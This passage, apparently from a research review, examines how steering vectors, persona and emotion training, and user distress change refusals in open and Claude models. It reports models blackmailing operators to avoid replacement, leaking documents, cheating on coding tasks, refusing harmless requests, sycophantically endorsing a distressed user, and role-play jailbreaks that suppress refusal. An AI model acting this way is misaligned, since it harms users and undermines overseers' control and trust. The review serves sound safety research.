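The effect seems to depend on the text rather than the person. In the published examples, the hidden instruction is signed with the user's name. If the vectors had made the model distrust the user, it should have become warier of a message that claimed to come from them. The vectors may control how much weight the model gives to a stretch of text more than its opinion of whoever wrote it. A relationship would have to work differently, because it concerns one person across many messages.

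A third benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, gives the assistant emails revealing that its operators are about to replace or restrict it. Raising trust made most models more likely to leak confidential documents that an outsider had asked for, but generally did not make them more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had asked for. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that trust mainly affects whether models do what others ask.

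That conclusion fits the effects of raising trust better than those of lowering it. Qwen3.5-27B resorted to blackmail in 64 to 76 per cent of runs without steering and in 0 to 8 per cent at the lowest trust setting, depending on the version of the scenario. An assistant that doubts the emails has less reason to think it faces replacement, which could explain the drop, but general caution could explain it equally well. Each rate comes from 25 runs of a single prompt, so small differences between versions mean little.

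### What the vectors might contain besides trust

Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may also capture doubt or sycophancy, although they found them nearly perpendicular to refusal and sycophancy directions. The vectors may also capture caution, since many of the distrusting replies tell the user to double-check something or suggest a safer method. If five months of conversation affected the assistant as these vectors do, the office manager might simply get instructions for opening her filing cabinet without a reminder to check that she is allowed to open it.

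The vectors are hard to interpret because the training method selects whatever has the desired effect on replies, whether or not the model uses anything similar in ordinary conversation. For example, a vector added to the user's message could affect later layers in the same way as an extra instruction not to hedge. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) warns against assuming that a steering vector works through the circuit the model normally uses, because monitoring based on that assumption could be unreliable.

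Lasnier and colleagues show that steering with the trust vectors is enough to change the assistant's reliance on the user and, in some models, its refusals. They don't report whether activations in unsteered conversations lie further along these vectors when the user has given the assistant good reason to rely on what they say.

### Removing refusal from the training data

Assistants usually help the users they trust and refuse the ones they don't, so any study that derives a trust direction from conversations has to account for this. Lasnier and colleagues had the assistant help both kinds of user. A smaller informal project, described in a blog post by an applicant to a research training programme, had the assistant refuse both.

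The author used two small Llama models and had another model write conversations in which users requested restricted information or asked about technology that could be misused. Some users seemed responsible and others manipulative. In one dataset, the assistant helped the responsible users and refused the manipulative ones, so a probe for trust could succeed by detecting refusal. In the other dataset, the assistant refused everyone, though it acknowledged that the responsible users seemed trustworthy.

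Directions from the two datasets had about the same effect. Steering along either one made the smaller model respond to almost all of 200 harmful requests, and removing the part that overlapped with a compliance direction made little difference. These results suggest that the effect does not depend on whether the training conversations include requests that were granted.

The control equalises what the assistant says in the transcript, where its final reply to both users is a scripted refusal. But the probes read activations just before that reply, when the model could already be more inclined to refuse a manipulative user. The direction could still contain some of that inclination.

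The steered replies were also more likely than those produced by steering towards compliance to give the request an innocent purpose, such as education, or to move to a related, safe topic. Replies that change the subject don't count as refusals, so the response rate overstates how much harmful help the model gave.

In another test, the author showed the smaller model short self-descriptions and asked whether the writer was trustworthy. With the trust vector added, its answer was yes for people who described themselves as deceptive and for people who mentioned only traits such as being left-handed. With the vector subtracted, the model gave evasive answers but didn't call anyone untrustworthy. If the vector tracked the model's opinion of the user, subtracting it should lower that opinion, so this asymmetry is a reason to doubt that it does.

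The author acknowledges such doubts. The vector might make the model view any request favorably, whoever sends it. It might also encode a scientific or educational setting instead of trust, because the training users all had plausible professional reasons for asking. The author makes no strong claim about the mechanism.

### Trust learned from descriptions of users

Training can also change a model's trust. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that gave them different expectations of users. They also measured trust with a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can pass any part of it to another player, who receives three times as much and decides whether to give anything back.

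Kumar and colleagues showed the models a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had exploited their partners. The copy trained on documents about helpful users still sent $4.30 on average, while the copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents. The second copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided what to return, so it wasn't just keeping its money. When they repeated the experiment with OLMo 3.1 32B, the exploitative-user copy again sent more to the device than to the person.

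For the exploitative-user copy of Qwen, a good record also counted for less when the other player was an AI user. After ten fair exchanges, this copy sent $7.30 to a person described in general terms but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The helpful-user copy sent about $8.60 to each. The records describe how the player treated other people, so these results are evidence about the effect of reputation, not of a relationship with the model.

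Money sent is an imperfect measure of trust because it also reflects generosity. With no record available, even the exploitative-user copy sent more money than the original model did, although it reported much less trust on a questionnaire.

The exploitative-user copy was more helpful than the original model on malicious requests and less helpful on benign ones, the reverse of what sensible distrust would produce. Kumar and colleagues let each model choose between full help, limited help, a clarifying question and refusal, and scored the choice from 1 for full help to 0 for refusal. The copy scored 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original, and 0.79 on benign requests, compared with 0.87.

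They also tested whether a user's earlier requests changed how much the models helped. Before the final request, the model saw five others from the same user, with either helpful or exploitative purposes. When the final request could serve either purpose, an exploitative history made the original model infer bad intent 9 percentage points more often, and three of the fine-tuned copies 26 to 29 points more often. When the final request was openly malicious, the history barely changed how much these models helped, moving the help score by at most 0.05.

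### Why steering a persona barely changed trust

The exploitative-user copy also scored higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits, so its distrust might have come from a change in the assistant's own persona rather than a belief about users. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used directions for hundreds of roles and character traits. Other researchers had derived these directions from the model's activations as it answered questions in each role. The difference from the exploitative-user copy to the helpful-user copy pointed towards caregiver, optimist and altruist, and away from saboteur, spy and hacker.

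Steering the models along a combined persona direction, by amounts comparable to the natural difference between the two copies, changed the money sent by at most 9 cents, compared with a natural gap of $1.66 between the copies. In a separate test, preventing the copies from drifting far from the model's usual assistant persona widened the gap in money sent from $1.77 to $2.26.

The persona difference between the copies is therefore easy to detect but seems to have little effect on how much they trust others, at least along the directions tested. This counts against the idea that the exploitative-user copy distrusts people because it has taken on a saboteur persona. The copies could still have a representation of trust in the user, which these tests don't address because the persona directions came from the model playing roles, not from its judgements of other people.

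Even for personas, the null result has limits. The best-aligned single role or trait had a cosine of only about 0.4 with the difference between the copies. It therefore accounts for about 16 per cent of the difference's squared length (0.4²), and most of what training changed lay in other directions. Kumar and colleagues say that their tests don't completely rule out a persona mechanism. They also measured how steering affected money sent and beliefs about users, but not refusals.

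Lasnier and colleagues did change trust by steering, but they used vectors optimised to change replies, whereas the persona directions came from averages of activations. When Holmov and colleagues steered a model's beliefs about its user, raw activations also worked much less well than a vector trained to change the model's answers. So if steering along the average difference between friendly and cold conversations did not change refusals, that would be only weak evidence against a rapport effect.

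## How the assistant's own persona affects refusal

Five months of friendly conversation could change the assistant's own persona as well as how it represents the user. In a user-based explanation, the model comes to represent the office manager more favourably, treats her filing cabinet request as innocent and never forms a refusal. A persona-based explanation is that the model has taken on a more compliant persona and would be just as lenient with anyone who took over her keyboard. The most direct evidence for a persona effect comes from Zhong and Li, who steered two chat models towards a compliant persona and nearly eliminated refusals in one of them. But they induced the persona directly, so their results provide little evidence about whether a relationship would produce one.

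### The compliant-persona experiment

Zhong and Li studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B using an adapted version of Anthropic's *persona vectors* method, which applies difference-in-means to replies with and without a trait. For the compliant persona, they instructed the model either to answer every question in full or to withhold, deflect or refuse, and took the activations just before the reply. The resulting vector was mostly at right angles to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal signal.

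They then gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT while adding the persona vector at a layer past the middle of the network. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, or removed the persona component, at an earlier or later layer. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start. A language model also scored how much harmful information each reply leaked, from 0 for none to 3 for several concrete steps.

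| Condition | Llama: refused | Llama: leakage | Qwen: refused | Qwen: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 0.05 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 0.61 | 31.9% | 0.99 |
| Persona, with refusal added early | 2.6% | 0.01 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
| Persona, with refusal added late | 42.8% | 0.65 | 69.6% | 0.60 |
| Persona, with refusal added at two late layers | 65.5% | 0.22 | 70.0% | 0.48 |
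| Persona removed two layers before it was added | 1.9% | 0.64 | 28.1% | 1.14 |
| Persona removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 0.07 | 67.1% | 0.37 |
| Persona removed two layers later | 85.9% | 0.29 | 75.7% | 0.62 |
| Persona removed four layers later | 49.8% | 0.54 | 38.3% | 1.06 |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 0.59 | 32.3% | 0.93 |

### Computed but not expressed

Zhong and Li build on Lee, Breck and Arditi's account of refusal as a series of stages. In Llama, adding the refusal signal early barely increased refusals. Adding it after the persona vector had entered raised them to 42.8 per cent, or 65.5 per cent when they added it at two layers. Early addition should have restored refusals if the persona had stopped the model from writing the signal, so they conclude that the model still computes the refusal but the persona keeps it from reaching the output.

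One of the paper's own checks supports this. The same late additions produced no refusals on 50 harmless questions, so the added signal did not simply make the model refuse every request. The late layers must still have carried something that marked the harmful requests. However, the harmless questions were plainly innocent, like asking for the capital of France, and borderline requests might have given a different result.

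The results for the early additions are harder to interpret. The study classed 95.8 per cent of Llama's replies in that condition as bypasses, meaning harmful replies that got past refusal, yet they contained almost no harmful information. A reply counted as a bypass if either of two automatic judges flagged it. One judge rated 98 per cent of these replies unsafe, while the other gave them an average harm score near zero. Replies that neither refuse nor give harmful information may be broken text.

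Adding the refusal direction early also seems to cause separate damage. Removing the persona component two layers after it was added brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9 per cent, but only to 31.9 per cent when the early refusal signal was also present. An extra refusal signal should not have reduced refusals. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their claim of mediation on the removal tests instead.

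In Llama, adding the signal at a single late layer raised refusals by 41 points without reducing average leakage, so the replies contained more refusal phrases but no less harmful information overall. Adding it at two layers did reduce leakage.

The design also guaranteed part of the conclusion. The experiment added the persona vector past the middle of the network, so it could not have found that a persona changes how the earlier layers process a request. A persona that developed during a conversation could affect every layer, because the conversation is part of the model's input.

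### What removing the persona can show

The most striking figure in the removal tests is the return to 96.8 per cent in Llama, almost exactly the unsteered rate. But this removal took place at the same layer as the addition. If $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{p}$ the persona direction scaled to length one and $a$ the amount added, removing the component along $\hat{p}$ gives

$$(x + a\hat{p}) - \big((x + a\hat{p}) \cdot \hat{p}\big)\hat{p} = x - (x \cdot \hat{p})\hat{p}.$$

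The amount $a$ cancels out, so the later layers receive the activation they would have had without steering, minus any persona component it already contained. Any steering vector would pass this test unless refusal depended on that original component. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how the persona suppresses refusal.

Removing the component two layers before the addition can't test the explanation either, because the vector hasn't been added yet. Zhong and Li treat the failure of this early removal as evidence that the effect occurs in a narrow band of layers, but only the later removals help to locate it.

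Those later removals are more informative because they don't undo what the layers in between have already computed from the added vector. They only stop the residual stream from carrying the vector to subsequent layers. When the vector was removed after two layers, Llama refused 85.9 per cent of requests, so most of the effect depended on later layers. Removing it after four layers restored refusal to only 49.8 per cent, apparently because much of the persona's influence had already passed into other signals.

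Removing a random direction two layers later left refusals at 1.6 per cent, which rules out that removing any direction would restore them. This is a weak control, because a random direction overlaps very little with the persona vector, so removing it leaves nearly all of the vector in place. In their text, Zhong and Li also compare the 1.6 per cent with 96.8 per cent, which comes from removing the persona vector at the earlier layer. The fair comparison is with 85.9 per cent, the result of removing it at the same layer as the random direction, and the gap is still far too large to be chance.

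These results show that later layers respond to the vector, but they don't establish mediation, because the same vector is both the cause and the supposed intermediate step.

### How much of the effect is a persona

Under persona steering, 56.2 per cent of Llama's replies to harmful requests were neither refusals nor bypasses. The study labels these replies "degenerate" and describes them as typically incoherent or off-topic. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a persona through the residual stream tends to damage coherence, so some of Llama's replies probably were incoherent. It also reports that steering just three attention heads largely avoids this damage.

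But incoherence may not explain them all. The steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently, and 25.9 per cent of Qwen's replies to harmful requests fell into the same category without steering. Some of these replies may be refusals that the phrase detector missed, such as a warning about the danger or a safer suggestion. If so, the true fall in refusals is smaller than the measured drop from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent.

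"Persona" may also be too broad a word for what Zhong and Li steered. Their compliant vector contrasts a model told to answer with a model told to refuse, so we should expect adding it to reduce refusals. In their conference abstract, they claim only that personas "can condition refusal".

Zhong and Li also built vectors for eight traits that relate more closely to how an assistant treats people, including supportive, nurturing, patient and hostile. Steering with these vectors changed how hostile and emotionally attuned the replies were, but they did not report the effects on refusals. A friendly relationship seems more likely to make an assistant supportive than to act as an instruction to withhold nothing, so the supportive vector would have been a better test of rapport. They also extracted a vector for the user's persona, which could have been used to test the user-based explanation in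 the same models, but they did not test its effect on refusals either.

### Personas that come from text

An assistant's character can change without anyone directly altering its activations. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) had language models take part in classic psychology experiments and found that giving them either of two personas made them refuse far less often than giving them none. The study did not test a role with no personality, such as a bare name, so having any role at all might have been enough to reduce refusals.

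Bosco and Srinivasan studied role-play prompts that draw a model into a character to get past its refusals. They isolated the component that such a prompt adds to the model's activations. The attack succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time when they only removed this component, 38.0 per cent when they only strengthened the refusal signal, and 17.5 per cent when they did both. When they only strengthened refusal, the model sometimes opened with a disclaimer, then drifted back into character and complied.

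This is hard to explain if a persona only holds back a refusal the model has already formed, because removing the persona should then have released the refusal, as it largely did in Zhong and Li's experiment. The role-play text may also have changed how the model interpreted the request, or the removed component may have captured only part of the character.

Ordinary emotional messages can shift the persona too. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that strong emotion from a user sometimes pushed the default assistant into a theatrical, immersive mode. A small Gemma 3 model switched at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted over several turns. The study didn't measure refusals, but Llama's gradual drift is the kind of change that would have to occur if rapport works by changing the persona.

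Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, studied what carries a persona from one turn to the next. They used a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but edited the activations the model had stored for its own earlier replies. The edit moved these activations back towards the model's usual character along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the default assistant from other personas. When asked who it was, the model called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. The persona therefore persisted at least partly through the activations stored for the model's own replies.

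In a second experiment, the researchers held the model near its usual character only while it was writing. Its activations on the user's messages hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the same axis describes the user when the model reads and the assistant when it writes. The user's messages were the same in both conditions, so the activations might just reflect the text. Both experiments are preliminary and use a single conversation, but they suggest that a direction alone doesn't show whether it represents the user or the assistant.

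### What each explanation predicts

If a persona persists mainly through the assistant's own replies, a full transcript should preserve it better than a few saved notes, which usually leave those replies out. Guo and colleagues found more harmful responses with only three notes in the prompt, which fits the user-based explanation better. But some of their notes described the assistant as the user's friend, which could have created a friendlier persona without any earlier replies.

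Trust and warmth usually increase together, so the two explanations are easiest to distinguish when one is present without the other. Suppose a hospital's software identifies a user to the model as a verified nurse, and she is curt throughout the conversation. If refusals depend on what the model believes about the user, it should answer her borderline question about a drug dose more readily than a stranger's. If they depend on a warm persona, her verified status should make little difference, because nothing in the conversation has made the assistant friendlier.

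| Situation | User-based explanation | Persona-based explanation (warm persona) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted user, cold exchange | Fewer refusals than for a stranger | About as many as for a stranger |
| Doubtful user, warm exchange | At least as many as for a stranger | Fewer than for a stranger |
| A stranger takes over a warm conversation | Refusals return | Refusals stay low |

The first row applies only if the persona is warm. Zhong and Li's persona was compliant, and an assistant can be compliant without being friendly. If the curt nurse had spent an hour giving orders that the assistant carried out, the assistant might have taken on an obedient persona, and both explanations would then predict fewer refusals. A test would need to hold both the tone and the number of granted requests fixed.

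Refusal rates alone also can't show where the change occurred, a point *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes about encoded prompts. A researcher could check whether the model still represents the request as harmful. If it does but helps anyway, that rules out the main user-based explanation, which is that a better opinion of the user makes the request look innocent. If it doesn't, either the user or the persona could explain the change, because a persona may also alter how the model judges the request. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For writing phishing emails, its value was low in the default assistant and high in an evil persona.

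The trust-steering results could also reflect a persona effect. Lasnier and colleagues found that steering along refusal or sycophancy directions did not reproduce the effects of their trust vectors, but they did not test a persona direction.

The two influences may also act independently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately in five models, giving the assistant a political persona in some runs and giving the user a political identity, a stated opinion or both in others. The assistant's persona accounted for 11 to 25 per cent of the variation in the political stance of its answers, but at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved that stance. If the same is true of refusals, a warm persona and a trusted user would each reduce them by about the same amount whether or not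 the other was present, and evidence for one effect would not be evidence against the other.

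## Warmth and emotion in the conversation

Warmth mainly makes models agree with users more. Its effect on refusals is smaller and less consistent. The distress that often comes with intimate conversations can make models refuse more. Most of this evidence comes from changing the assistant's warmth through training or steering, and very little comes from conversations with friendly users.

### Training models to be warm

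Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to write more warmly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned the models on the rewrites. Error rates on questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. When three of the models were instead fine-tuned on cold rewrites, they did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors.

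Warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had also reported this. But Ibrahim and colleagues had taken care to preserve refusals. They drew their training data equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals, so the models also learned to decline warmly. A model can therefore become warmer without refusing less, but other warm training data might still weaken refusals. AdvBench could also miss a small drop in refusals, which would probably appear first on borderline requests.

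One of their tests came close to measuring the effect of familiarity. They had the user express closeness to the model in a sentence added to some questions, though a single sentence is a poor substitute for a relationship. The added sentence did not significantly change the accuracy gap between warm and original models, whereas one expressing sadness widened it from 7.4 to 11.9 points.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that emotional training data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned four small models on different sets of conversations and measured how often each complied with 300 harmful requests:

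| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues (talk about feelings) | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

Llama complied with 94 per cent of the requests before training, so its compliance had little room to rise. In the other three models, training on EmpatheticDialogues raised compliance by 22 to 35 points. Training on replies rewritten to be warmer, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done, raised it in two of the four models.

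Warmth may not be the cause of these increases. Cheung and Yang cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, and they had no cold version of their data for comparison. In another experiment, they made the users in the training conversations blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies warm and calming. All four models became warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful requests. Changing only the users' messages also improved safety, but it didn't make the models warmer. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from how users behave in the training data. A model trained only on warmth towards agreeable users may learn to go along with people as part of being warm.

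### Emotion vectors in Claude

Fine-tuning can change much else besides warmth, and steering allows a narrower test. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about characters who felt the emotion, without ever naming it. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions to get a vector for that emotion. They then removed from these vectors the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations, which reduced the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

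The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller, changing the dose from safe to dangerous raised activation along the "terrified" vector.

Steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally gave reasons to doubt this politely, such as the paintings that hadn't come true. When steered towards "loving", it treated the predictions as a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes.

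Sofroniew and colleagues did not report how steering affects refusal rates. They found the "angry" vector active in some refusals of harmful requests, but this could just reflect the refusals' disapproving wording. When they asked Claude to choose between two activities, steering towards "blissful" while it read about one of them made Claude more likely to choose that activity, and steering towards "hostile" made it less likely. A warm emotion might therefore make a request more appealing, although stating a preference is different from carrying out a harmful task.

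Positive emotions did not generally make Claude less safe. In one scenario, an earlier snapshot of the model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering and in none when steered towards "calm". Steering towards "calm" also made the model less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks.

### Whose emotion the vectors describe

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two varied independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other speaker. Both sets apply whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The direction for the assistant's joy during its own turn is close to the direction for the user's joy during the user's turn. Conversations between two unnamed people gave much the same directions.

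The model can therefore distinguish a friendly user from a friendly reply. But the original emotion vectors resemble the set for the current speaker, and mostly represent the user's emotion in the user's messages and the assistant's emotion in its replies. So the sycophancy result is better evidence about warmth the assistant expresses than about warmth from the user.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting mood. A probe trained to detect a character's emotion, even when the character hid it, did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. They suggest that the model may look up earlier emotional content when it becomes relevant. If so, five months of warmth would not accumulate as a stored feeling, and the model would have to retrieve it from old messages or notes.

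### Emotional intensity and refusal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, measured refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They described emotions along two axes, valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense), which are also the main axes of the emotion vectors in Claude. Lowering arousal raised refusals from 8 to 86 per cent on XSTest, a benchmark that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Raising it cut refusals from 87 to 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and also made the models more sycophantic. Steering along random directions had no systematic effect.

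Sun and colleagues propose that steering along the valence and arousal axes affects refusals by changing which words the model is likely to produce. Refusals depend on words such as "sorry" and "can't", which differ in valence and arousal from words such as "sure" and "here". If so, steering could change refusals without changing how the model assesses the user or the request.

A warm conversation can be quiet or excited. If these results carried over to ordinary conversation, quiet affection would, if anything, make refusals more likely, while shared excitement would make them less likely. The two studies seem to disagree about sycophancy, since steering towards "calm" increased it in Claude while lowering arousal reduced it in the open models. Calm is pleasant as well as quiet, so the pleasantness might explain the increase in Claude, or the models may differ.

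### Distressed users and harmless requests

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, varied the emotion the user expressed instead of steering the model. They put either a calm or a distressed sentence before the same request, for example by describing the user's thoughts as calm or racing. Distress raised the share of harmless requests that got no real answer from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.7 to 22.9 per cent in Qwen3 8B. Both models still refused almost all harmful requests.

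The rise in Llama is only three more requests out of 128, so it could be due to chance. The rise in Qwen is 19 more requests, but its exact size depends on the judge. The main results imply that 27 of Qwen's 128 replies to distressed users lacked a real answer, but a separate classification of replies to the same requests found only 18.

To test whether distress also moved the models towards refusal internally, Miao and colleagues trained a linear probe on calm requests to separate those the model answered from those it refused. It read the activations at the last token before the reply, and its weights gave a refusal direction. Distress moved harmless requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, and hardly moved harmful ones. They also measured how strongly each model favoured starting its reply with a refusing word:

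$$M = \log \frac{\text{total probability of refusal tokens}}{\text{total probability of compliance tokens}}$$

Distress raised $M$ by 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen, which multiplies the ratio by about 2 and 25 respectively. However, $M$ doesn't reliably predict whether the model will refuse. In Llama, $M$ favoured refusal for 108 of the 128 harmless requests from distressed users, yet the model answered most of them.

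Miao and colleagues then came close to testing whether a set of refusal-related features mediates the effect of distress. They left the distress in the prompt and subtracted the average shift it caused in those features. This lowered the share of harmless requests that Qwen left unanswered by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a control that used random features. Distress had raised that share by 17 points, so this shift explains only a small part of the effect. A much stronger correction lowered the share to 7.3 per cent in both models. In Llama, though, it lowered refusals by 14 points for distressed and calm users alike, so it was reducing refusal in general.

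When the researchers made the distress part of the request itself, the models refused outright less often. Instead, they often offered comfort without answering. Llama did this in 34 of 124 harmless cases and Qwen in 36.

The distress results seem to conflict with the arousal results, since distress is an intense emotion and raising arousal reduced refusals in the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The results may differ because raising arousal by steering makes the model's own reply more intense, whereas a distressed user may prompt a subdued, careful one. The effect of distress on harmful requests isn't settled either, because Miao and colleagues cite a study by Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) in which stressful text made models comply with more of them. Neither the arousal study nor the distress study compared a friendly user with a neutral one.

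### Drift away from the usual assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far different kinds of conversation move three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, from their default persona. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies that stayed in the role. They also averaged its activations over replies it gave as its default persona. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average over the roles, so a high score on it means the model is close to its default persona.

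Frontier models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual character when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and when users pressed them about their own awareness.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. This is evidence against a persona that builds up over a long relationship, although what a user says also depends on their earlier messages.

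A model can drift along this axis without becoming warmer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default assistant include supportive, patient and generous, so a model could move away from that default by becoming less kind.

Lu and colleagues used role-play to test whether drift leads to harm. The model first answered an unrelated question in a given role, then received a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the usual assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The demon role produced more harmful replies than the angel role, even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The researchers did not repeat this test with models that had drifted during emotional conversations, so the result may not apply to those models.

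They limited drift with activation capping, which sets a floor $\tau$ on the model's score along the axis. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

With a floor of 5, for example, capping raises a score of 3 to 5 and leaves a score of 8 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of general ability. Steering towards the assistant also reduced harmful replies, mostly without increasing refusals. The models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

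In the emotional conversations, the main failure was agreeing with the user too readily. One simulated user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which claimed it had never interacted with anyone like them. When the user later spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea. With capping, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested connecting with other people. The user needed the model to disagree with them rather than refuse a request.

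### Separating distress, intimacy and length

Distress, intimacy and length tend to increase together in such conversations. People confide more as they keep talking, and what they confide is often painful. Length alone can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because coding conversations could run for as many turns and caused little of it. But Lu and colleagues did not test a close, cheerful user or a distressed stranger who only wanted a quick answer, so they could not separate distress from intimacy.

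Distress and intimacy could even have opposite effects on refusals. Distress in a single message made Qwen leave more harmless requests unanswered, so a study of intimate conversations that also contain distress might find no change in refusals even if intimacy reduced them. The office manager's conversations, however, were friendly but mostly practical. They resemble the coding and writing conversations more than the therapy-like ones, so her assistant would probably still be close to its usual character when she asks about the filing cabinet.

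Greater agreement could still affect refusals indirectly. A warmer assistant may be more willing to believe a claim that makes a borderline request look harmless, such as the office manager's statement that the cabinet is hers. Tests on AdvBench could not show this effect, because its requests are harmful whatever the user claims. Warmth is therefore more likely to matter for requests like hers than for openly harmful ones.

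## Whether trust and refusal are separate directions

The trust and persona vectors that change refusals are probably distinct from the refusal direction, but they may still act through it in later layers. Cosine similarity, the usual measurement, can't rule that out. Reported cosines between such vectors and a refusal vector range from almost zero to 0.88, mostly because the researchers built the vectors in different ways.

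| Study | What the vector stands for | How the researchers made it | Overlap with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | A user's bad character | Yes and no answers to questions about the user | Cosines of 0.88 (selfish), 0.76 (power-seeking) and 0.74 (unlawful), with a mean of 0.59 across personas |
| Zhong and Li | A compliant assistant | Instructions to share or withhold information | Cosines of −0.18 (Llama 3.1 8B) and −0.28 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
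| Lasnier and colleagues | The assistant's trust in its user | Training on pairs of trusting and distrusting replies | Average cosines between −0.02 and 0.02 in three models |
| Informal blog-post project | The user's trustworthiness | A probe trained on responsible and manipulative users | Steering still worked after the author removed the overlap |

The refusal vectors differ too, since only Ghandeharioun and colleagues made theirs from yes-or-no questions instead of harmful and harmless requests.

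### Why the 2024 cosines are so high

As noted earlier, the vectors in the 2024 study may all partly encode answering yes, which would make them resemble each other whatever else they contain. Suppose a vector has three numbers, for answering yes, refusing and being selfish. The refusal vector might be (4, 3, 0) and the selfish vector (4, 0, 3). Each has length 5, so their cosine is

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 3 \times 0 + 0 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.64,$$

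although they have only the "yes" in common. A vector for agreeing to answer, (4, −3, 0), would have a cosine of 0.28 with the refusal vector despite meaning the opposite.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. They paired each prosocial persona with the negative of its opposite, such as altruistic with not selfish, so the two vectors in each pair should have similar meanings. Vectors that pointed towards "yes" were more similar to one another than those that pointed towards "no", regardless of the trait they described. The pattern was especially strong in the middle layers, where the researchers measured the cosines in the table.

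The mean cosine of 0.59 is therefore a fairer baseline for these vectors than zero. The variance was 0.05, so the standard deviation was about 0.22 and the selfish vector's cosine was only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that excess may reflect the content of the personas. When the researchers compared only vectors in which "yes" meant having the trait, the personas that raised refusals formed a separate group from the middle layers onwards.

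They conclude that a persona vector's cosine with the refusal vector predicts its effect on refusals. The personas with the highest cosines did have large effects, but the refusal vector doesn't fit this claim. Its cosine with itself is 1, yet subtracting it raised the response rate much less than subtracting the selfish vector did. If the two vectors pointed in the same direction, subtracting them should have had similar effects, unless one was much longer than the other.

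### Why the later cosines are lower

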